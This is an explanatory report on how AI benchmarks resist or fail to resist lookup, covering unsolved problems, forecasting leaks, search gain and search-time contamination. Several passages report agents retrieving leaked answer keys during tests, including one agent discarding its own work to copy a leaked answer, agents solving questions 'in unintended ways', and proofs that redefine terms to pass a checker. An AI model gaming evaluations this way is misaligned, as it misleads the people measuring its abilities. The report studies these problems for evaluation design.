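An unsolved problem has no answer key that could leak. *UQ* (Nie, Liu et al., 2025) collects 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from mathematics to history and science fiction. Language models screen each proposed answer, and people then check the answers that pass. The best model passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and early human checks confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

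An answer that passes the screening may well be wrong. Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions correctly, and the screening accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. It would accept 14% of all answers, but only about a third of those would be correct (0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32), and the people checking them would still have to reject the rest.

A question can also remain unsolved on Stack Exchange just because few people have tried it, and its answer may well be on another site. UQ therefore partly tests browsing. Famous open problems in mathematics are less likely to have a solution already online, since many people have looked for one and would have noticed it.

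Some mathematical problems ask for an object that is very hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses 50 such problems, each with its own checking program. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists the drawbacks of this format. Most open problems ask for a general proof, so they don't fit it. The checking programs can be faulty, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might not accept a correct solution. Epoch AI also estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems are unsolvable, because the object they ask for may not exist.

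Expert referees can judge any kind of proof, but they have to review each new system's proofs from scratch. In the second round of *First Proof*, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per submission. At two hours per review and $100 an hour, the roughly 100 reviews would cost about $20,000. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, though these were privately solved problems rather than open ones.

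Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark needs no referees because a program checks every step of each proof. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open in August 2026, he chose 68 that he considered both important and difficult. Each is stated in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a model must prove or disprove it.

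A faulty translation is the closest equivalent here to a wrong answer key. If the Lean statement is easier than Erdős's question, a model could prove it and get credit without solving the original problem. The team used an existing public library for 50 of the statements. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom compared each with the original. The checker also guards against cheating, for example by rejecting a proof that redefines a term to make the statement trivial.

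According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could use an offline collection of mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none. This is weak evidence of a gap between GPT-6 Astra and the others, because a model with a 4% chance of solving each problem would score zero about 6% of the time (0.96⁶⁸ ≈ 0.06).

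One run cost up to about $20,000 per model, since almost every attempt used its whole budget. Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The model solved one problem in all six attempts. Luck played a part in some of the other successes, since it solved two problems in only one attempt out of three.

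These scores probably understate what the models can do in mathematics, because a model may find a proof and then fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points, was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose. A later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

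### Questions about the future

Nobody can look up the result of an election that takes place next month. In a forecasting benchmark, the evaluator asks a model for the probability of an event, waits for the outcome, and then scores the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasting 50% every time always scores 0.25, which serves as the baseline for guessing.

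A single forecast is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true probability is 70%, someone who knows this will average a Brier score (squared error, where lower is better) of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50%. With forecasts like these, the gap is smaller than the margin of error until there are about 80 independent questions.

Writing the answer key takes almost no work if the question defines the event clearly. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that evaluators may have to wait months or years for the answer. Many researchers therefore take a question that already has an answer, tell the model to forecast as if it were an earlier date, and restrict its searches to pages from before that date.

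Date limits on web search don't reliably keep out information about later events. *Pitfalls* shows results for "wuhan" dated before December 2018 and for "jan 6" dated before 2020, and both contain hints of the later events that made the terms famous. A page can keep its old date after someone updates the text. A single leak may be enough to give the outcome away. If 2% of results leak, an agent that reads 50 of them will find at least one leak about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64).

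*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how leaked information affects forecasts. The team rated documents from date-limited Google searches by how much they revealed about later events, then gave a model different selections of them. The model's Brier score was 0.24 with only leak-free documents, the same as with no documents, and 0.108 with documents that leaked strongly. A forecaster who put 51% on the correct outcome of every question would score about 0.24, and one who put 67% on it would score about 0.108.

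Other search services have the same problem. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested date filters from several providers, and all of them let through later information. Google's Gemini scored 0.137 with filtered results from the search service Tavily and 0.080 with results from Exa. Both scores are far better than any tested model achieved with evidence from before the outcome was known, and better than those of the market prices at which people were trading bets on the same events.

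Leaks are hard to remove afterwards. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used a second program to recheck 2,272 search results for information from after the forecast date. A date alone isn't enough to identify a leak. An article that mentions a central bank meeting on 10 December is a leak if it reports what the bank decided, but not if it only gives the bank's calendar.

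Even if search were filtered perfectly, answers could leak in two other ways. A model may have memorized the outcome if its training data cover the period when it happened, and larger models tend to memorize more. The choice of question can also give the answer away. Suppose someone asked in 2024 whether a new bridge would open before 2030. An evaluator who replays the question in 2026 can use it only if the answer is already known, which usually means that the bridge has opened. A model can therefore infer that the answer is probably yes without any information about the bridge. To prevent this, *Pitfalls* recommends replaying only questions whose answers would be known by now whichever way they turned out.

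*ForecastGym* avoids the problem with date filters by saving the search results before the outcome is known and replaying them later. In this setup, no model beat the market. A blend of the models' forecasts and the market price did worse than the price alone. When the models made simulated bets against the market and sold at the next price update, all four lost money. Models that scored well on replays that leaked later information may therefore have had very little forecasting skill.

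### How long does each kind last?

| Why the answer is not on the web | What supports the key | What costs most | When the resistance ends | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists never published it | Agreement among experts, or a measurement | Experts' time, or an experiment | When models can infer it from related material | Practical judgement in a narrow field |
| The author keeps the solution private | The author's solution and a reviewer's check | Hours or days to check each problem | When models can solve it, or the solution leaks | Ability to solve hard problems that experts can solve |
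| Nobody has solved it | A formal proof, or referees | Attempts and the checking of each answer | When somebody publishes a solution | Ability to add to human knowledge |
| The event has not happened | The event itself | Waiting, and writing new questions | When the outcome is known | Judgement under uncertainty |

Forecasting questions have the most predictable lifespan. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) puts it, each item "expires at resolution", so a live benchmark needs a constant supply of new questions. Questions that take longer to resolve last longer, but evaluators must wait longer to score them.

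Open problems may stay unsolved for decades, or many may be solved at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page shows that 17 of the 68 problems had a solution by 29 October 2026, less than two months after the first results. OpenAI had released over 700 proofs that month, which settled many of the 17. The release doesn't affect models whose training data end before the solutions appeared. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the solved problems, but then at most 51 remain, and those are probably harder. If almost every model scores zero on them, the benchmark is of little use for comparing models.

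As models improve, they can solve more private problems, even if nothing leaks. In one of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) from FrontierMath's Tier 4. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score on the corrected version of Tier 4, with 88%, according to Digital Applied. The corrections account for part of the difference.

VCT scores have risen more slowly. The best score went from o3's 43.8% in spring 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 57.8% in September 2026, though the two figures may not be fully comparable, since the second leaves out refusals and the question set has changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) now gives the set's full size as 279 questions. Models had beaten the typical expert before the test came out, but they remain far from a perfect score. The questions they still miss may require know-how that no text contains. Or many of the remaining answer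 keys may be wrong, in which case better models would make little further progress. The scores would look the same either way, and the surest way to tell would be to test the disputed answers in a laboratory.

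## Do the questions still resist, now that models and search are better?

A question can resist search and still be easy for a model. No page gives the 17-hour answer to the generator question, but a strong model can work it out without searching. Other questions are hard for a model but easy to look up, such as who was mayor of a small Norwegian town in 1911. If a model's score on Google-proof questions rises from 40% to 90%, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model got better at science or its search tool got better at finding answers.

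### Search gain and recovery rate

An evaluator can separate the model's contribution from that of search by giving the model the same questions twice, once closed-book and once with search. The search gain is the accuracy with search minus the accuracy without it.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly closed-book and 66 with search, a gain of six points. Search may have corrected six of the 40 misses and changed nothing else. Or it may have corrected 16 misses and spoiled ten right answers, because the model trusted bad pages, like the reader who copies 23 hours from a page about generators. The recovery rate is the share of closed-book misses that search turns right. It is 15% if search corrected six misses and 40% if it corrected 16. The loss rate is the share of right closed-book answers that search turns wrong. With closed-book accuracy A, recovery rate r and loss rate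 l:

search gain = r(1 − A) − lA

The recovery rate is the better measure of whether questions resist search, because it covers only the questions the model missed without search, but lucky guesses inflate it. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 40. It will get about ten of those right and miss 30. On a second run, still without search, it will guess right on seven or eight of the 30, for an apparent recovery rate of 25%. About as many of its earlier lucky guesses will turn wrong, so the overall gain is about zero. An evaluator therefore needs a second closed-book run for comparison, or questions without options.

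Published results often give only the accuracy with search and the accuracy without it. A reader can then estimate the share of missed questions that search fixed by dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of questions missed without search. This net recovery rate is too low if search also turned some right answers wrong.

### GPQA from 39% to 96%

In 2023 GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, five points more than the non-experts with web access. The table shows some later scores. The 2024 figures are the developers' own, as listed in *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), and the GPT-5 score is from Epoch AI's own test. The next two scores are developers' claims from There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, and the last is an independent result from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

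| Model | Date | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | A larger GPQA set | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Diamond | 50.6% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | Diamond | 73.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Diamond | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Diamond | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Diamond | 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Diamond | 96.3% |

The change of question set explains only a little of the rise. Li and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, on both Diamond and GPQA's extended set of 546 questions. It scored 58.1% on Diamond and 51.8% on the extended set, so switching to Diamond raised this model's score by about six points.

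Exaggeration by developers doesn't explain it either. Epoch AI compared eight developers' claims with its own runs of the same models. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as questions on which non-experts reach 34%, but that figure must come from a larger set, because the rule for choosing Diamond questions caps non-expert searchers' average at one in three. Subtracting 34% from the model's 96.3% therefore compares scores on different sets of questions.

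Models normally take GPQA closed-book, so the rise in scores reflects what they learned in training and how well they reason. It doesn't show that the answers became searchable. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1-preview four months apart. o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored almost 23 points higher, and new web pages are very unlikely to explain the difference.

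Training data come from the web, though, so a model may have learned an answer from a page that no human searcher opened, or from a copy of the test. A closed-book score doesn't show whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out.

### Three search agents under five conditions

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested what search adds. Their main concern was search-time contamination, in which a search agent retrieves the test question, its answer or other material derived from the test during the evaluation. In May and June 2025 they ran three Perplexity agents, Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research, on HLE's 2,500 questions and the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They also ran each agent four times on all 448 questions in GPQA's main set.

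The team counted an attempt as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models. They detected copies by looking for the benchmark's name in the web address. Agents retrieved copies on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA attempts, depending on the agent. Access to HLE and GPQA is restricted on Hugging Face, but other users had re-uploaded them without the restriction. In one log, Deep Research discarded its own calculation and gave the answer from the copy.

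These rates apply only to Perplexity's agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The check also misses copies on other sites. A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), found some leakage in every benchmark it tested.

On HLE, the agents did better on contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 points for Sonar Pro and about 20 for Deep Research. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies added only about half a point to the overall HLE score (0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5).

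The team then compared five conditions on each benchmark:

- normal search
- no search
- search with Hugging Face blocked
- search of Hugging Face only
- search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release

Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were far higher with normal search than without it. Deep Research's score roughly tripled on HLE and more than doubled on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores only a little by comparison. The date limit also lowered scores, especially for Deep Research on HLE, but they stayed well above the scores without search. So the web already had a lot of useful material before the benchmarks came out, unless Perplexity's date filter, which relies on the dates recorded for each page, let many later pages through.

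HLE's organisers had run their searchability filter with Sonar models just before Han's team began, yet search still greatly helped Sonar agents on the remaining questions. One reason may be that the auditors removed only questions whose answers were easy to find. Another may be that a page can help without stating the answer, such as by giving a definition or a formula.

The tripling may also overstate how much search helps. Perplexity built Deep Research around searching, and with search switched off, Deep Research may reason less well than an ordinary model.

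GPQA scores hardly changed in any of the five conditions. Han and colleagues concluded that models can answer most GPQA questions without the web.

### Does GPQA need no web?

Han's conclusion is reasonable for the questions that the agents answered closed-book, but only the questions they missed can be used to test whether the answers are on the web.

Search may have corrected some wrong answers even if the overall score stayed flat. If an agent missed a quarter of the questions and search corrected a tenth of those misses without introducing new errors, its score would rise by 2.5 points. With 448 questions, a change that small is hard to distinguish from noise. Search could also have corrected many wrong answers while making as many right answers wrong. Han's team released its complete logs, so anyone could count both kinds of change.

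GPQA Diamond is nearly useless for measuring recovery with the best current models. A model that scores 95% misses about ten of the 198 questions. If search corrected three of those misses, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate would run from about 7% to 65%. If it corrected none, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Repeating each question four times would give 40 attempts, but on the same ten questions.

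Some of the ten questions probably have wrong answer keys. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so it missed about seven questions, and Recchia's specialists disputed seven of Diamond's answers, though these may not be the same seven. Searching for scientific evidence shouldn't lead a model to a wrong key, so if search did make a model switch to one, the model most likely found a copy of the test.

### Adding search to weaker models

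Weaker models miss more questions, so testing them shows better what search can recover. Without search, QwQ-32B-Preview missed 83 of the 198 Diamond questions. Li and colleagues gave it access to Bing in three ways.

In the simplest version, the program searched once for the question itself and gave the model the top ten documents. The model then answered a net one more question correctly than it had without search. When the model could decide when to search and what to look for, the net gain was seven questions. The full system, Search-o1, also condensed each page to the parts relevant to the current reasoning step. Its net gain was 11 questions, which raised the score from 58.1% to 63.6%.

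So searching for the question as written barely helped, but looking up individual facts while solving it did. For the generator question, too, separate searches for the half-lives and the decay equation would probably help more than searching for the whole question.

A gain of 11 questions is a net recovery rate of 13% (11/83), but some of it may be luck. If search corrected 21 misses and turned ten right answers into wrong ones, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. If search turned no right answers into wrong ones, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The published accuracies don't show how many right answers were lost. Li's team also used the closed-book answer whenever a search run ended without an answer, which may have hidden some losses.

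Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were in chemistry. The biology score rose from 68.4% to 78.9%, a gain of only two questions out of 19. A better model helped more than search did, since o1-preview, without search, scored almost ten points higher than Search-o1.

In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) used a private library instead of the live web. The library, CompactDS, holds 380 billion words from web pages, books, academic papers, teaching materials and online forums. The team removed paragraphs that closely matched the test questions. For each question, the program retrieved the passages closest in meaning and added them ahead of the question text. The paper gives the main-set results by subject, and weighting these by the number of questions in each subject gives the totals in the first four rows.

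| Model | Questions | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPQA, 448 questions | 28.6% | 31.0% | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA, 448 questions | 29.9% | 32.4% | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | GPQA, 448 questions | 37.9% | 37.9% | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA, 448 questions | 61.2% | 57.1% | −4.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Diamond | 58.1% | 63.1% | +5.0 |

The two weakest models scored only a few points above chance without retrieval, and retrieval barely changed their scores. They may be unable to use what they read. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with retrieval in all three subjects, so the passages must have misled it on some questions it could answer alone. QwQ gained the most, perhaps because it reasons at length and can ignore irrelevant passages. Qwen had no net change because it gained seven questions in physics and lost seven in biology and chemistry combined.

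Llama 3.1 8B scored about 34.4% with teaching materials alone, slightly better than with the whole library. When Lyu's team used Google instead of CompactDS, PDFs alone, which include lecture notes and solutions to problem sets, raised the model's score to 34.6%, while PDFs and web pages together raised it only to 31.9%. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they fit the idea that most of GPQA's answers don't appear on a page, though the knowledge needed to work them out often does.

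Copies of the test can also affect results with search. Google search initially raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 29.9% to 33.3%. After Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs that overlapped with the questions and blocked Hugging Face, search raised it only to 31.9%. Up to 1.4 of the original 3.4 points may therefore have come from material related to the test.

A better search tool can help a model answer more of these questions. *ReasonIR* (2025) trained a program to find passages useful for reasoning, and reports that it raised a model's GPQA score by 7.1 points compared with no search. A commercial web search engine helped less than the trained program did.

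Subtracting one study's score from another's is not a sound way to measure the gain from search. Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.4% closed-book on Diamond in Li's tests and 61.2% closed-book on the main set in Lyu's. That difference of almost 18 points is much larger than any gain from search in these studies, and it must come largely from the questions, the prompts or other test details.

### HLE with and without tools

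Models still miss enough HLE questions for evaluators to measure what search adds. When HLE launched in January 2025, the leading models scored below 10% closed-book. By August, according to Han and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had reached about 25% without tools, while Grok 4 Heavy had reached 50.7% with web search. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 56.8% without tools, according to Hugo Bowne's summary of Anthropic's figures. So a model without tools in 2026 did better than one of the best search systems of the previous summer, if the two scores cover comparable questions.

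The questions may no longer resist search. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that people often mix scores on the full exam with the usually higher scores on its text-only questions. Comparing one model with and without tools avoids most of this problem. The DeepSeek figures in the table are the developer's own, as quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Net recovery rate |
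|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

Mythos Preview missed fewer questions, so it had less to gain from search. For the same reason, the gain from search can shrink as models improve, even if search works as well as before. The net recovery rate adjusts for this, and DeepSeek's is still higher than Mythos Preview's.

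With tools, Mythos Preview could run code as well as search, and it could work through up to three million tokens. The 7.9 points therefore include any gains from calculation and longer work. DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools in detail.

The two developers may also have treated copied answers differently. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE, had another Claude model read the logs, and marked any answer that came from material about the exam as wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check found three more such cases, and Anthropic lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. If DeepSeek did not make similar checks, some of its larger gain could come from copied answers.

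HLE's faulty questions also make recovery look lower than it is. If a fifth of the exam had answer keys that no honest searcher would match, those questions would account for 20 of the 43 points that Mythos Preview missed closed-book. Its net recovery rate on the remaining misses would be about 34% (7.9 / 23.2 ≈ 0.34), compared with 18% on all misses.

The latest models rank differently on HLE and GPQA. The software company Vellum, repeating OpenAI's figures, reports that GPT-6 Astra has the highest published score on GPQA Diamond but scores 57.2% on HLE with tools, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%. A few questions decide the order near the top of GPQA, while HLE with tools also tests how well a model searches.

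Search can add little to a model's score for reasons other than missing pages. In *PoTRE* (2026), search improved all four reasoning methods tested on HLE, but it added less than one point out of 100 on a test of professional finance. The paper's explanation is that finance questions depend more on judgement than on access to information. If a model misses a GPQA question because of an algebra mistake, finding every relevant page may not help either.

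### A searcher with a language model

GPQA's non-experts answered its questions in 2023 using a web browser. A history graduate who pasted each Diamond question into GPT-6 Astra today would score about 96% without understanding the answers. Diamond is therefore no longer Google-proof for people who can use that model, though it may still be for people who have only a list of search results.

To measure how much a model adds, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared non-experts' searches with and without a language model on the same questions from eight biology benchmarks. The ten people who took the written tests had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, and they alternated between tasks with language models and tasks without.

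For the tasks without models, participants could use the internet but had to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI-written summaries. For the other tasks, they could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts with the internet scored about 22%. People got credit for a question only if they picked every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely worked. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31.0% for experts.

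The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. Comparing novices with and without models is fairer because the time limits were the same. Across all the tests, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds.

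Unlike GPQA's averages, the trial also shows how scores changed over time, because participants wrote down their best answer at regular intervals. Scores with the internet alone stayed largely flat, while scores with models improved on most tests. This suggests that more time doesn't help people much if they lack both the background and a model. It is weaker evidence about GPQA's searchers, who were highly skilled in other fields and could earn large bonuses, whereas most of Zhang's written-test participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers.

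The HLE part of the trial is too small to be conclusive. It used 18 questions, with one person for each. People working with models scored 27.8%, equivalent to five right answers, and the best model alone scored 21.1%, about one question fewer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models work well together on such questions, but a difference of about one question is weak evidence. They stopped the HLE part early because a few participants had found the exam's questions online in full.

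Elsewhere, models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. About 83% of the participants with models tried to check the information the models gave them, and some must have rejected right answers. A novice's score with a model therefore depends on both the model and how well the novice uses it.

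The advantage of having a model disappeared on one long virology task, where the team gave everyone the research paper the task depended on (53.4% with models, 58.2% without). The models may therefore have helped people on other tasks mainly by finding knowledge for them. But this was a single task, the team had accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

A person and a model can also make up for each other's mistakes. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) gave people and Gemini 3 Pro the same search tool for questions about a collection of documents. Each answered about 82% correctly, but they often missed different questions. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which implies that at least one of them was right on about 93% of the questions. People mostly failed by misreading a document, while the model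 failed about as often by not finding the right document as by misreading it. Working together, a person and a model may therefore be able to answer questions that neither can answer alone.

### What would a new baseline have to specify?

A single human score can no longer cover all of this. Anyone rerunning GPQA's human baseline in 2026 would need to test people on the same questions under several conditions.

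| Who answers | With what | What the score would show |
|---|---|---|
| New non-experts | Web search with links only | Whether people find more answers than in 2023 |
| New non-experts | Web search and a named model | Whether a layperson can now get the answer |
| The same model | Nothing | How much the model can answer closed-book |
| The same model | Web search | Search gain, recovery rate and loss rate |
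| Specialists | Web search with links only | How far expertise still helps |

"Non-expert" would need a definition for each subject. Li and colleagues reproduce GPQA's human scores by field on the extended set, where chemists scored 45.6% on biology questions and biologists scored 28.8% on chemistry questions. If they guessed at random whenever they hadn't found the answer, the chemists found about 27% of the biology answers and the biologists about 5% of the chemistry answers. Changing the mix of non-experts could therefore move the baseline by several points even if the web stayed the same.

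These human scores also make some claims about models look too strong. *Agentic Reasoning* (2025) claims that its search agent beats human experts in all three subjects on the extended set. But the agent scored 53.1% on the chemistry questions, while chemists scored 72.6%. It beat only the physicists and biologists, who are not experts in chemistry.

Even "novices" differ widely in educational background. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of laboratory work with 153 participants, lists the education and field of study of each group. About 88% of participants had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, unlike the film and English graduates in Zhang's written tests. A new GPQA baseline should report the same details, along with participants' prior experience with language models.

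The evaluators would also have to record the search dates, the search engine, whether AI summaries appeared, and the exact model and its settings. They would need to block copies of GPQA, or at least check the logs for them. People should have the same time and bonuses in both human conditions. They should also note when they settled on an answer and whether they found it, worked it out or guessed.

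Testing the links-only condition with one attempt at each of the 448 main-set questions would cost about $15,000 at GPQA's earlier rate of about $33 an attempt, and the margin of error would be about 4.4 points. Since the original 34% is also uncertain, the evaluators could detect a rise to about 40%, which would mean that people now find about 20% of the answers instead of 12%.

Testing people with access to a model on GPQA Diamond would waste money, because they could copy a leading model's answers. That condition would need new questions that the chosen model often misses, and specialists would have to validate the answer keys before anyone counted those misses as the model's errors.

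## How do questions and answers leak onto the web, and what protects them?

Evaluators publish benchmarks for others to use, and some users post copies where search engines can find them, as has happened with GPQA and HLE on Hugging Face. Questions also appear in papers that print samples and in forum threads where critics dispute an answer key. Any of these pages can make a Google-proof question easy to look up.

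HLE had spread widely across the web within about a year of its launch. Anthropic blocked 27 URL patterns when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on HLE in early 2026. The list covers Hugging Face, the organisers' own sites, homework-help and document-sharing sites, research papers, a Hacker News thread, a post on X, and several blog posts and news articles.

Some questions were on the web before anyone put them in a benchmark. Several medical benchmarks consist of questions from real exams or practice tests, which exam-preparation sites publish with the answers. Keeping the benchmark file secret does not remove the answers from those sites.

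### Leaks in training and leaks during the test

A leaked question can reach a model when a developer trains the model on a copy, or when a search agent finds a copy during the test (search-time contamination).

Leaks into training data are hard to prove from a model's answers alone, but a sharp drop in accuracy on newer questions is one warning sign. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones.

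NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* points out that search-time contamination can affect even a benchmark newer than the model. But it is easier to investigate, because the agent's log shows which pages it opened. An evaluator can block those pages and run the question again. Anthropic did this for 11 BrowseComp questions that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. The agents still got eight of them right, so an agent that finds a leaked answer may not have needed it.

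### Three kinds of leak

Han and colleagues looked only for copies on Hugging Face. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Yongjie Wang and colleagues looked for leaks across the web and sorted them into three kinds by how much they reveal.

Suppose the generator question is part of a published physics benchmark. If the benchmark's download page appears in the search results, that is benchmark metadata leakage, even if the agent never opens the page. If the agent opens a forum post where a student copied out the question and got no reply, that is question-context leakage. If it opens a homework site that prints "17 hours" under the question, that is explicit answer leakage. A page that explains decay chains is not a leak, even if it helps the agent answer the question.

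Wang's team detected each kind differently. For metadata, a program checked the web addresses in the search results against a list of patterns, including sites such as GitHub and Quizlet, the benchmarks' names, and general words such as "quiz" and "test". This method probably flags many innocent pages, since a page about blood tests may well have "test" in its address. For question context, a program measured the longest run of text that a page shared with the question, as a fraction of the question's length.

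To find explicit answers, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro read each page together with the question and the answer key. It was supposed to flag a page only if long passages matched the question word for word and the right answer appeared with them. People who checked its flags agreed with about 95% of them on one benchmark and all of them in a sample from another. In that sample, which contained at most a dozen leaks, the model missed one leak in six.

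The main tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba whose logs record every query, page and reasoning step. It answered 6,803 questions from six sets:

- MedQA, from the US medical licensing exam
- MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams
- the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge
- MedXpertQA, from licensing and specialist exams, with ten options per question
- Medbullets5op, practice questions that a study site posted on Twitter
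- HLE-149, a vetted set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE

The team left out the shorter half of the MedMCQA and MMLU questions, which were more likely to need only simple recall. The table combines some groups that the paper reports separately.

| Set | Questions | Agent found an explicit answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy where it found an explicit answer |
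|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| Medbullets5op | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73% | 76% | 89% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28% | 41% | 74% |

The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. It scored about 85% on the rest, so if the leaked questions were equally hard, the leaks added only about 2.5 points to its overall score, while search as a whole added 15. The true effect of the leaks may be somewhat larger, because the detector misses some of them and is designed to ignore reworded questions.

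Wang's team reports that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% on the HLE subset. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score on HLE-149 (24.8%) and its score on the questions without metadata leakage (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the gap may be luck. The agent correctly answered 21 of the 72 questions with metadata leakage and 16 of the other 77, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

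### Why explicit answers matter most

In four of the six sets, the agent did better on questions with metadata leakage than on the remaining questions, and in the other two it did worse. This makes sense, because a benchmark's name or web address doesn't contain the answer. A page that only repeats the question also gives the agent little new information, although the article the question was based on might help.

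Comparing groups of questions can also mislead, because an agent that struggles with a question searches for longer and has more chances to find a leak. Leaks would then be more common on hard questions and could seem to lower accuracy. Wang's team assumed that the groups were equally hard. Some groups were also very small, such as the nine Medbullets questions with explicit answers.

Tracking the agent's answers within a single question avoids most of this problem. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time when it found an explicit answer and 79% of the time one step later. On MedQA, the figure rose from 8% to 90%. Question-context leaks had a much smaller effect on MedMCQA, where accuracy rose from 14% to 26%. The starting figures understate how often the agent could already answer correctly, because a step without a provisional answer counted as wrong.

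Even an explicit answer didn't always help immediately, because some websites list the options in a different order. The agent could pick the wrong letter and correct it a step or two later.

The team also estimated how much each kind of leak changes the chance of reaching the right answer at the next step:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches the right answer at step t if it hasn't done so already, and h₀(t) is that chance without any leak. Each x stands for one kind of leak and changes from 0 to 1 once that leak occurs. A leak multiplies the chance by e^β, the hazard ratio.

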